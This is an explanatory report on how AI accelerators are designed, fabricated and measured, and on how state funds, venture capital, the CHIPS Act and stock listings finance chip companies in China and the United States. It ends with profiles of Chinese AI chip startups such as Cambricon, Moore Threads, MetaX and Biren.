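# Chip startups and semiconductor innovation in China and the United States, and what they mean for frontier AI

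## How AI chips are made and how output is measured

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that does the matrix arithmetic on which AI models run. Companies install tens of thousands of these chips in data centres, first to train a model and then to answer its users. The computing power the chips supply, usually shortened to "compute", limits how large a model a company can train and how many people it can serve. American companies design most of the world's AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of the best ones to China since October 2022, and China is building its own industry with state money, startups and one very large company, Huawei.

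Every leading AI chip takes work in several countries, and a country that leads at one step may depend on others at the next.

### From design to server

Nvidia's Blackwell, a chip that reached customers in late 2024, is made in the usual way. Nvidia, a Californian company, is fabless, meaning it owns no chip factories. It designs chips and pays a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs, to produce them. Nvidia's engineers write a description of what the circuit must do. They use specialised software to turn the description into a layout of billions of transistors and the wires between them, and to simulate the result, because a mistake found after manufacture causes months of delay. The two largest vendors of this software, Synopsys and Cadence, are American. Nvidia has more than 90% of the market for datacentre GPUs (graphics processing units), which include Blackwell,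 according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026).

Sometimes several firms share the design. Google designs the architecture of its own AI chip, the TPU, while another American company, Broadcom, does the physical layout and orders the chips from the foundry (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025). Design firms keep a good deal of the money. *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, the 2025 paper cited above, estimates that a Blackwell B200 costs around $6,000 to produce. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts the price of the B200's successor, the B300, at roughly $40,000. The two chips differ somewhat and the margin has to cover years of engineering, but a gap that large helps explain why so many startups go into design. The other reason is that a leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars.

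The finished layout goes to TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's chips. TSMC builds the circuit one layer at a time on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects the layer's pattern onto the film, and etches away or adds material according to the pattern. A leading chip needs dozens of layers and spends months in the factory. A saw then cuts the wafer into dies, individual pieces of silicon that each carry the circuit.

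A process node is a generation of this technology. Nodes are named in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser transistors, which lets a designer fit more arithmetic circuits into the same area of silicon. But the number no longer measures any part of the transistor, and foundries apply it loosely, so density is the safer comparison. Epoch AI gives about 224 million transistors per square millimetre for the TSMC process behind Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, and 113 million for the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading foundry.

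Much of that difference comes from lithography, the step that projects the pattern. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, which is too coarse to print the finest features of a modern chip in a single exposure. A foundry can split a layer into several precisely aligned exposures, but each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light and can print most of those layers in one exposure. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells EUV machines, and China cannot buy them, so SMIC uses DUV. The tools for etching, depositing and inspecting come largely from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

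Fabrication is the most concentrated business of all. TSMC held 71% of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2025, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2025). Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026) reports fourth-quarter shares of 70.4% for TSMC and 7.1% for South Korea's Samsung. SMIC came third, with almost $2.49 billion in revenue compared with TSMC's $33.7 billion. Most of SMIC's business is in mature chips for cars, appliances and industrial equipment, which can be made on older nodes with DUV machines.

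Demand has kept rising since. The ten largest foundries earned a record $53.49 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), and SMIC was closing the gap with Samsung. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) describes a shortage of leading-edge capacity. It also reports that TSMC's lead has weakened, as Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did.

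A processor die is of little use for AI without fast memory beside it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of dies made of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Thousands of very fine wires connect the stack to the processor, delivering data far faster than memory elsewhere on a circuit board could. Each Blackwell chip has eight stacks. Two South Korean companies dominate the HBM market. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix held 50% and Samsung 33%, while Micron of the United States held 18%, according to rounded figures in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. HBM is in short supply everywhere, and the shortage is worst in China.

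Advanced packaging joins the pieces into one working chip. A lithography machine can expose only about 850 mm² at a time, which limits the size of a single die, so Nvidia builds Blackwell from two dies of nearly the maximum size. The packager mounts both dies and the memory stacks on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring that carries data between them. TSMC also does this work for Nvidia. China is better placed in packaging than in fabrication. Epoch AI points out that JCET, Tongfu and Huatian built up scale over decades as the world's chip companies outsourced assembly, and that US export controls omit much of the equipment for the newer stacking methods.

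Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, then mount the packages on boards and add ordinary processors, networking, power supplies and cooling. Nvidia's standard Blackwell system is a rack of 72 chips. Each B300 chip is rated at about 1,100 watts, so 72 of them draw about 79 kilowatts, not counting the rack's other equipment.

### Yield, and why large dies are hard

Every wafer has defects, and a single speck of dust can ruin the die on which it lands. Yield is the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random, the chance that a die escapes all of them is

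Y = exp(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI works through an example with the processor of a Huawei phone, which measures 137 mm². Suppose that 70% of these dies work. Then D is −ln(0.70) / 137, or about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. An 800 mm² AI die from the same production line will catch 2.1 defects on average, and its yield is exp(−2.1), about 12%.

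A 300 mm wafer has room for about 88 dies of 800 mm², ignoring waste at the edge, and at this defect density only 11 of them work. If the designer halves the die to 400 mm², the wafer holds about 176, the yield rises to 35%, and 62 work. That is enough for 31 two-die chips, each with the same silicon area as one 800 mm² die. Joining smaller dies in a package is therefore attractive, provided that the maker can test them first and the joining seldom fails.

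Real factories get higher yields on large dies than the formula predicts. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more of the wafer clean, and designers build in spare circuits so that they can switch off a faulty part and sell the rest. The 70% figure is also an assumption. Even with these corrections, yield falls steeply as dies get larger, so a foundry with an immature process can make phone chips at a profit and still struggle with AI chips.

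### Measuring a chip's speed

Analysts and regulators convert chips to a common scale, starting from the peak arithmetic speed on the data sheet, because a simple count would give a 2020 model the same weight as a 2026 model.

American export rules use total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, set out the formula in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

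TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The industry counts that as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That figure, from the data sheet, already counts each step as two operations, so the TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

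The H100 is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, but its speed multiplied by bit length is almost the same. Multiplying by bit length prevents a chipmaker from getting under a limit by quoting its speed in another format. If formats give different results, BIS uses the highest. It ignores the faster speeds that makers advertise for sparse matrices, in which the chip can skip zeros. The main threshold in 2023 was a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. TPP is still the unit in a November 2026 rule on remote access to data centres, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

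Researchers prefer to add up whole fleets of chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of accelerator shipments, divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's Ascend 950DT can perform 1,000 trillion operations per second, so each chip counts as about half an H100-equivalent.

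H100-equivalents and TPP usually agree, but they can diverge for frontier chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the B300 at about 4,500 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 14,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers. Its 8-bit speed makes it equivalent to 2.3 H100s. TPP uses whichever format scores highest, so the B300's TPP is 14,000 × 4 = 56,000, or 3.5 times the H100's. Which ratio is fairer depends on whether a given model still works well with 4-bit numbers.

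Chips also fall short of peak speed because their arithmetic units spend a lot of time waiting, most often for data from memory. A B300 can read 8 trillion bytes per second, so to run at full 8-bit speed it must perform about 560 operations on each byte it reads. When a language model writes an answer for one user, the chip has to read the model's weights again for every token (a word or a piece of one). With 8-bit weights, it performs only two operations per byte, one multiplication and one addition. Operators recover much of the lost speed by serving many users together, so that the chip reads the weights once for all of them, but each user's conversation takes up additional memory and bandwidth. BIS (2026) acknowledged the problem in a January 2026 rule that pairs a TPP limit with a separate limit on memory bandwidth.

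Each chip in a Blackwell rack can send data over the network at 900 gigabytes per second to other chips in the rack, but at only 100 gigabytes per second to chips outside it. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes tens of thousands of chips, so a lot of data has to travel between racks.

Software may matter as much as either. Epoch AI cites measurements by the research firm SemiAnalysis of one Nvidia rack running two different programs for serving models. Each chip produced 1,920 tokens per second with the first program and 9,228 with the second, at the same speed for each user. Utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that a chip achieves in real work, is higher for Nvidia, whose software layer, CUDA, is much more mature than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Comparisons in TPP or H100-equivalents therefore probably overstate Huawei's performance relative to Nvidia's.

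### Better chips, more chips, more companies

People who compare the "pace of innovation" in China and the United States may mean different things by it, and a country can do well on one measure and badly on another.

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia datacentre GPUs released since 2007 and fitted exponential trends to them. Peak speed with 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years. Memory size and bandwidth took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double, so processor speed has grown faster than memory for most of two decades. Launch prices doubled about every five years. "Huang's law", a better-known version of the trend named after Nvidia's chief executive, shows nearly twice the rate of progress because it compares 16-bit speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer ones.

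A doubling time also converts a lag in years into a gap in speed. If speed doubles every 1.43 years, a company three years behind Nvidia sells chips that are about a quarter as fast as Nvidia's, and a company four years behind sells chips that are about a seventh as fast. To keep the ratio steady, a company has to improve its chips as quickly as Nvidia does.

Total compute is the number of chips made times the speed of each, and the two can grow at very different rates. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025 and will produce 5.9 million in 2026, an increase of less than a third. Because the newer chips are so much faster, the 2026 output amounts to 23 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts all the AI chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had delivered by the start of 2026 at a little more than 15 million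 H100-equivalents. These are estimates, since the companies publish few unit figures, and Epoch AI gives most of its numbers a 90% range that spans about a factor of two. With ranges that wide, a tenfold gap between companies is reliable, but a gap of 20 or 30% means little.

The third sense is more new companies, measured by foundings, funding rounds and stock market listings. These counts are easy to find, but it is also easy to read too much into them, because a startup may spend years on its first design and then has to compete for the same foundry and memory capacity as everybody else. Epoch AI expects Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba to compete with Huawei for Chinese-made HBM, so it projects that Huawei's share of the output of CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. As long as memory is the limit, entrants like these mostly divide up a fixed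 number of chips. They add to the total only if one of them gets more work out of the same memory or finds a design that doesn't need the scarce part, and such a company needs investors who will fund it for several years before it has a product to sell.

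## Who pays for chip companies in China and the United States

In China, the long-term investor in chip companies is often the state. The central government, provinces and cities all run chip funds, and regulators decide which companies may sell shares to the public. American chip companies have relied mainly on venture capital, the stock market and very large customers. The US government became a major source of money only with the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Since August 2025, it has often demanded shares in return for funding, which brings its approach closer to China's.

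### The Big Fund and the state money around it

The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, buys stakes in chip companies instead of giving them grants. The government set it up in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan and added a second phase of about 204 billion yuan in 2019. The third phase, registered on 24 May 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), according to Caixin's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into ‘Big Fund III’ to Boost Chip Development* (2024). That is about as much as the first two phases combined.

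Phase III has 19 shareholders. The Ministry of Finance holds 17.4% and an arm of the state-owned China Development Bank holds 10.5% (TechNode, 2024), which puts their commitments at about 60 billion and 36 billion yuan. The other investors include state-owned banks and investment firms linked to local governments (Fortune, 2024). The commitments are registered amounts, which shareholders usually pay in over several years. The fund doesn't publish the kind of account that American auditors produce for the CHIPS Act, so outsiders can't tell how much of phase III's money had reached companies by late 2026.

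China's Big Fund has started to swap some of its stakes in factories, which are hard to sell, for publicly traded shares. In June 2026, it became SMIC's third-largest shareholder after SMIC bought out the fund's stake in a Beijing subsidiary and paid in SMIC shares (Cao, 2026, *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout*).

Smaller funds draw on local governments, state insurers and the chip companies themselves. In June 2026 a group of companies set up a 3.91 billion yuan ($577 million) fund in Shanghai (Cao, 2026, *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund*). The memory maker CXMT holds 30% through a subsidiary, a Shanghai local-government fund 20% and a unit of Alibaba 10.2%, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Çinli şirketler, çip sektöründe uzun vadeli yatırım için özel sermaye fonu kurdu*. The fund is meant to pay for long research projects that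 ordinary venture funds won't finance because they need their money back sooner. The Chinese term for this is "patient capital", and insurers are an obvious source of it because they collect premiums decades before they pay claims. Li (2026), in *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy*, reported that the state insurer China Life planned to put 4.999 billion yuan into a 5 billion yuan chip fund.

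China's tax relief for chip research immediately benefits only profitable companies. Since 2023, chip companies have been able to deduct 220% of their research spending from taxable profit. At China's standard 25% corporate rate, 100 yuan of research cuts the tax bill by 55 yuan, compared with 25 yuan for an ordinary expense. A startup that loses money has no tax bill to cut and can only carry the deduction forward, so it still needs an investor.

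Chips remain a priority in Beijing's latest industrial planning. The 2026 to 2030 plan for electronics manufacturing puts "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" first, according to People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026), a state media report. However, DW's *China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry* (2026) notes that the Communist Party's broader five-year plan plays down earlier goals of dominance in chips and treats them as one part of a larger computing system.

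### Getting the money out: Shanghai and Hong Kong

Early investors need a way to turn their shares into cash, which for a Chinese chip company usually means a stock market listing. The government controls how easy it is to list. The STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, opened in 2019 and accepted firms without profits. Regulators later tightened access, then eased the rules for unprofitable hardware companies in June 2025, according to Caixin's *U.S. and Chinese Chipmakers Tread Different Paths in AI Gold Rush* (2025). Four AI chip startups applied to list within about two months.

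Policy has affected how much technology companies raise from mainland listings. The total fell from $15.7 billion in 2023 to $2.7 billion in 2024, then rose to $3.6 billion in 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI, chip firms are driving an onshore IPO rebound* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. While the mainland was nearly closed to new listings, companies went to Hong Kong, where Chinese technology firms raised $6.6 billion in 2025. The mainland has since reopened. By 18 June 2026, technology listings there had raised $3.1 billion, more than five times the amount in the same period of 2025, and nearly 50 companies had applied to raise at least 126.1 billion yuan (about $19 billion).

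Share prices have jumped after these listings. By late June 2026, SJ Semiconductor, a packaging company, was trading at more than eight times its offer price, and Semight Instruments, which makes test equipment, at nearly 28 times. The increases benefit anyone who bought at the offer price or earlier, including any state fund, but the companies sold their shares at the lower price. At the later price, Semight could have raised the same sum by selling about one twenty-eighth as many shares.

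A venture fund that backs a Chinese chip designer is betting that regulators will let the company go public, as well as that its chip will succeed. The money raised in mainland Chinese IPOs fell by more than 80% between 2023 and 2024, and a fund that had planned to sell its shares in 2024 had to wait or have the company list in Hong Kong.

### American investors and customers

American chip startups begin with venture capital. Funds buy shares in young companies, expect most of them to fail, and count on the others going public or being bought by a larger company to cover the losses. This model suits chips poorly because a chip designer has to pay engineers, license design software and buy a first production run before anyone can test the chip, while a software company can show customers a product within months. When the Commerce Department asked the industry in 2022 what it lacked, some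 respondents said startups had difficulty raising money for research.

Big customers have changed how AI chip companies are financed. Goldman Sachs projected that US technology companies would spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to DW. That one-year total includes buildings and power, and is nearly 15 times the registered capital of China's Big Fund III. A large order finances a supplier more reliably than a grant, because the supplier can borrow against it or show it to shareholders. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI signed agreements with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom for chips that would draw 26 gigawatts in total, and AMD's shares rose 37% after its deal, as Caixin reported.

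Some deals between chipmakers and AI companies are circular. A chipmaker invests in an AI company, or gives it shares, and the AI company uses its improved finances to buy the chipmaker's products. This makes demand look larger than it would if every buyer paid from its own earnings, and a fall in AI share prices can reduce the supplier's orders and the customer's funding at the same time.

China has large customers too. A big order from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, helped raise the revenue of the AI chip designer Cambricon more than 43-fold in the first half of 2025. The two countries differ in the scale of such orders and in how many chips the suppliers can get made.

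### What the CHIPS Act paid for, and what it cancelled

The CHIPS Act targeted manufacturing, the part of the industry that American investors had been leaving. The US share of world chip fabrication capacity fell from about 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Congress gave the Commerce Department $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research, and created a separate tax credit.

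The tax credit may matter more than the grants. It began at 25% of the cost of a chip factory or a plant that makes chip equipment, and Congress raised it to 35% in 2025. For a $10 billion factory, the credit is worth $3.5 billion. A grant at the level Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "more appropriate", 4% of a project or less, would add at most $400 million. Only projects that begin construction before 31 December 2026 qualify, so companies have a strong reason to break ground this year even if they aren't ready to build. Fabless startups get nothing directly from the credit.

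The Commerce Department published its call for factory projects in February 2023 and announced the first final grant award in September 2024, more than two years after the law passed. By the end of January 2025 it had promised 19 companies up to $30.7 billion, about 59% of it for leading-edge processors and other logic chips and about 20% for leading-edge memory. TSMC, Intel, Micron and Samsung received the largest awards.

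Companies had received $13.1 billion by April 2026, or 42% of the $31.2 billion promised at that point, according to *Semiconductors* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Intel received $7.865 billion of that, on special terms described below. The other companies had received about $5.2 billion of the $23.3 billion promised to them, or 22%. Commerce pays as companies reach milestones, such as finishing a building or installing equipment, and some projects run until 2033, so the low share isn't necessarily a sign of trouble. Companies had completed 24 milestones and were still working on 125, nine of which were past their expected dates.

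Another 12 companies had signed preliminary terms but had no final award as of June 2026. Two of them, Bosch and Powerex, received final awards by mid-July.

The research programme went much worse. The Commerce Department awarded $7.4 billion to Natcast, a nonprofit that was to run a national semiconductor technology centre. Natcast signed up 200 members and planned three shared facilities, including an $825 million centre in New York where companies could experiment with EUV lithography. The facilities were meant to let startups and universities use machines they could never afford to buy. In August 2025 the department cancelled the award, saying that Natcast had been set up in violation of federal law, and Natcast laid off its whole staff the next month. Including other cancellations, $7.8 billion of the programme's $11 billion went back to the department.

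GAO calculates that Commerce had spent $506.8 million of the research money, about 5%. Most of that went to government laboratories. Another $64.1 million went to shutting Natcast down, and only $16.1 million had gone to companies and institutions with awards. GAO estimates the delay at two years or more. Commerce issued a new charter for the centre in April 2026 and plans to run the centre itself. A month later, its officials had no timetable for bringing private investors into the startup fund that the law requires.

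Since then, Commerce has made new promises, mostly to individual companies.

| 2026 | Recipients | Amount (up to) | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June | xLight (light source for EUV machines), SandboxAQ (AI search for materials), I-Pulse (silicon-carbide chips) | $900 million | Final awards |
| May | Nine quantum computing companies | about $2 billion | Preliminary |
| July | Seven companies in memory, optics, packaging and related fields | $874 million | Letters of intent |
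| October | Four companies in power chips and quartz | $389 million | Letters of intent |

Together these come to about $4.2 billion, a little more than half of what Commerce cancelled, and most of it is not yet final. The July group is the most directly relevant to AI. *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* (2026), from NIST, the Commerce agency that runs the programme, describes the group's purpose as research for the compute supply chain. The October money is less relevant. Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026) reports that $260 million of the $389 million would go to two companies developing nuclear fusion, Helion and Commonwealth Fusion Systems. The latest final award, reported in NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026), gives Diraq, a quantum computing company, up to $38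 million.

### The US government as a shareholder

Commerce now takes shares in many of the companies it funds. The three companies with final awards in the table agreed to provide equity, and each of the seven companies in the July group must give up a minority, non-controlling stake as a condition of funding (NIST, 2026). The quantum companies have the same terms. In July, Commerce also required equity or an equivalent for some factory awards. USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company, provided shares valued at $277 million in return for $277 million in funding, and warrants (rights to buy shares later) in return for a $1.3 billion loan.

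When a government buys shares in a company at full value, the deal is an investment and hardly a subsidy, because the existing owners give up a stake worth as much as the cash the company receives. The deal still helps a company that couldn't have raised the money elsewhere, as is the case for many chip startups. It adds little for a company that already has willing investors.

Cytera (2026), in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, praises the July awards for directing small sums of public money to bottlenecks such as advanced packaging and optical links, where they can attract private capital, and for avoiding permanent state ownership. The first argument is persuasive, but the second is doubtful because the government will own part of all seven companies and the Commerce Department has set no date for selling its stakes.

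The Big Fund works on the same principle, but it is a dedicated investor with a large pool of committed capital, while the Commerce Department is spending what remains of a research budget. The Big Fund also differs in that its owners include the same governments that license, tax and buy from the companies it holds. The Intel case shows that Washington now faces this conflict of interest too, which is already familiar in China.

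### Two failures

In November 2024 Intel won $7.865 billion from the CHIPS Act for six projects, with payment tied to milestones. Three months later it delayed the opening of its planned Ohio factory from 2026 to 2030, citing business needs and market demand. In August 2025 the government changed the deal, agreeing to release $8.9 billion and taking 9.9% of Intel's shares. Of that money, $5.7 billion was the remainder of the award and $3.2 billion came from a defence programme. The Commerce Department also removed the remaining milestones and agreed to count each project as complete once Intel had spent the amount of the award on eligible costs. Intel had already spent that much, so the department immediately declared all six projects complete.

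Court documents from a shareholder lawsuit suggest that Intel had little choice. A Commerce lawyer warned the company against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026). The board's minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive, but the directors approved them two days later. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the money. A hearing is set for 10 December 2026.

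Intel still makes chips, and in June 2026 it was still building in Ohio, but the condition attached to its public funding had failed. The government had been paying Intel to build factories on a schedule. Afterwards it owned shares in Intel, which no longer had to meet a schedule. The government kept one form of leverage, the right to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if the company gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business. This discourages Intel from selling its factories but doesn't require it to build new ones.

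Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing, or HSMC, failed much more completely. Its founders, who had no record in chipmaking, started it in 2017 to build a 128 billion yuan factory for advanced processors. A Wuhan district government put in money and land. In 2019 HSMC hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, as chief executive, and received an ASML lithography machine, which it then pledged to a bank for a loan. The majority owner never paid in the capital it had promised. In mid-2020 the district disclosed that the project was short of money, and that November it took over the company. HSMC dismissed its staff in early 2021 without having made a chip.

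The district wanted a leading-edge factory but lacked the expertise to judge whether these people could build one. A famous executive and an expensive machine looked like evidence that they could. Private co-investors are supposed to vet such deals, since they lose their own money if the plan is bad, but here they had almost no money at risk.

In mid-2022 anti-corruption investigators also announced cases against the general manager of the central government's Big Fund and several people at the firm that managed its investments. When phase III of the fund began two years later, Pan wrote in the South China Morning Post of a "track record of corruption" in state-led chip programmes. The scandals delayed the fund and removed some of its leaders, but Beijing responded by putting in more money than ever.

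### What the counts can and can't show

China had about 3,900 chip design companies in June 2026, and 87% of them had fewer than 100 employees. About 500 had 100 or more. The figures come from Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, in 每经网's *中国半导体行业协会魏少军：八成以上集成电路设计企业为小微企业* (2026), a short item on a Chinese business news site. Since a competitive AI processor takes hundreds of engineers, most of these companies can't be developing one, and many make simple parts for appliances or cars. Wei considered the share of small firms too high and said the industry was short of top engineers.

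Subsidies inflate the number of Chinese chip design companies, because a company that registers as a chip designer may qualify for local grants, cheap rent or tax relief. Sales are harder to fake. *China's IC design boom nears CNY1 trillion* (Li, 2026) reports that the design industry's sales were approaching 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) a year in mid-2026. It also describes gaps in computing architecture and in control of the software that programmers use. A count of American chip companies would understate the industry, because it would leave out Google and Amazon, which design some of the world's most widely used AI chips.

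Venture investment measures what investors expect, years before there are results. A few American rounds of $1 billion or more can dominate a year's total, so the number of rounds and their typical size better indicate how easily a new company can raise money. In China, it is hard to decide what counts as venture capital. A state fund may put money into a second fund that then invests in a startup, and adding up both investments counts the same money twice. The Shanghai fund led by CXMT is structured as private equity, but a local government holds a fifth of it.

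Listings are easier to count, and they show that investors can cash out. But the mainland totals above cover all technology companies, including robotics and AI software, and one large offering can dominate a year's total. CXMT alone planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion), more than all mainland technology listings raised in 2025.

The number of closures should indicate how many bad ideas an industry has abandoned, so a high number can be a healthy sign. It is a less reliable measure where a local government keeps a failing company open to protect jobs or its own reputation. In the United States, a larger company often absorbs a struggling startup and keeps its engineers, and bankruptcy records don't capture this.

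Research spending can rise without producing better chips. China's extra tax deduction for research gives companies a reason to book ordinary engineering or administration as research. In the United States, the amount Congress appropriates can be far larger than the amount recipients get. Almost four years after Congress appropriated $11 billion for research, award holders had received $16.1 million. Losses at startups can be a better sign of real effort. Moore Threads, a Chinese designer of graphics chips, spent 3.8 billion yuan on research from 2022 to 2024 and lost 4.6 billion, according to Caixin.

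Patents are probably the worst of these measures. For years Chinese local governments paid companies to file them, and officials counted filings when judging a district's progress. In 2021 the national patent office told local governments to phase out the payments by 2025. Many owners of patents from the subsidy years never applied for protection outside China, which suggests they didn't think their inventions were worth the fees. Some important advances, such as the settings that raise a factory's yield, never appear in patents because companies keep them secret.

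### Does state money make chips better?

Simple comparisons of the industry before and after a subsidy are unreliable. According to a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, US semiconductor companies began hiring in anticipation of government money as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier bill. That was 14 months before the CHIPS Act became law in August 2022. A study that uses August 2022 as its starting point would count those workers in the baseline and understate the subsidy's effect. But chips were scarce in 2021 and companies had other reasons to hire, so some of the increase might have happened anyway.

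Expecting a subsidy can also slow a company down. Samsung and TSMC delayed production at planned American factories while they waited for final awards, and TSMC cited uncertainty about the funding as one of its reasons. To test whether subsidies lead to better chips, and not only to more hiring, researchers would have to compare similar companies that did and didn't get the money, and follow them long enough to see what they made.

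The effect of state support is harder still to judge in China. The research firm Rhodium Group estimates, according to DW, that Chinese companies now hold about 30% of the world market for older "legacy" chips. SMIC earned record revenue of $9.3 billion in 2025. Subsidies, tax breaks and cheap capital surely contributed, but US export controls were tightening over the same years, which pushed Chinese customers towards domestic suppliers. SMIC might have found many of those customers without state support. Because the support and the controls coincided, nobody can observe what either would have done alone.

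The case for state direction is strongest where investments pay off slowly and partly benefit other companies. A company that spends ten years learning to make lithography machines bears the whole cost, while every chipmaker in the country gains a supplier that no foreign government can cut off. Private investors won't pay for that benefit to other companies. The state can also keep funding companies through slumps, and memory and foundry businesses have several bad years in every decade. China's position in legacy chips fits this argument, because the technology was already known and the main task was to keep building factories through years of low profit.

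Frontier chips are a less favourable case because nobody knows in advance which design or process will win, and officials tend to favour large, established companies or whichever project promises most, as Wuhan's district government did. The Congressional Research Service quotes critics of the Intel stake who warned of "inefficiency, politicization, and favoritism". China also has expensive capacity standing idle. Caixin reported in October 2025 that the mainland's AI computing centres were running at less than 30% utilisation, after a construction boom driven more by supply than by demand.

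Ryu Yongwook, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told DW that claims of Chinese progress are often exaggerated and that the country is nowhere near self-sufficiency. Tim Rühlig of the European Union Institute for Security Studies thought China might need a decade or so to catch up. If they are right, a larger Big Fund won't speed this up much, because China already spends heavily and the hardest things to get are machines and know-how that are not for sale. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, described the same limit as a buyer of chips in a July 2024 interview. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said, blaming the ban on advanced chips instead (quoted in Ostrovsky, 2026, *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*).

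## Chinese AI chip startups: Cambricon, Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Enflame

Money is largely no longer a problem for China's best-known AI chip startups either. Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Enflame, known in China as the "four little dragons", all went public between December 2025 and September 2026 and raised a combined total of about 23 billion yuan ($3.3 billion). Cambricon, which is older and larger, listed in 2020 and earned more than 3.7 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026. All five are fabless, so they still need outside suppliers for the manufacturing, memory and packaging of every chip they sell.

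### Where the companies came from

Cambricon began in March 2016 as a spin-off of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where the brothers Chen Tianshi and Chen Yunji had designed processors for neural networks. Its first product was a design that other companies could build into their own chips. Huawei used it in a 2017 phone processor, then replaced it with its own design. Cambricon moved into datacentre chips and lost money for years. In December 2022, the United States put it on the Entity List, so it can receive controlled American technology only under a licence. It made its first annual profit, 2.06 billion yuan, in 2025, according to *Cambricon doubles revenue on domestic AI demand* (Peddie, 2026).

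Zhang Jianzhong ran Nvidia's business in China before founding Moore Threads in 2020. Early backers included Shenzhen Capital Group, a state-owned fund, and the Chinese arm of Sequoia Capital. The company sold its first graphics cards in 2022. The United States added it to the Entity List in October 2023, and it raised about 8 billion yuan on the STAR Market in December 2025. *摩尔线程Q3营收同比增长1773.9%，归母净利润4926万元扭亏为盈* (卜, 2026) estimates that Zhang and the shareholders allied with him still control more than 30% of the company.

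MetaX was also founded in 2020, by engineers from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in GPUs. Its first big seller was the C500, which went into volume production in 2024. MetaX listed in Shanghai on 17 December 2025, twelve days after Moore Threads, at 104.66 yuan a share.

Zhang Wen, a former president of the facial-recognition company SenseTime, founded Biren in 2019 and hired chip engineers from larger firms. TSMC made Biren's first chip, the BR100, on a 7 nm process. The chip came out in August 2022 and looked competitive with Nvidia's products of the time. Two months later, the US introduced its first broad export controls. The US added Biren to the Entity List on the same day as Moore Threads, so Biren had to rebuild its supply chain before it had much revenue. It listed in Hong Kong on 2 January 2026 and raised HK$5.58 billion ($717 million), according to *China and the US Are Running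 Different AI Races* (Zhao, 2026).

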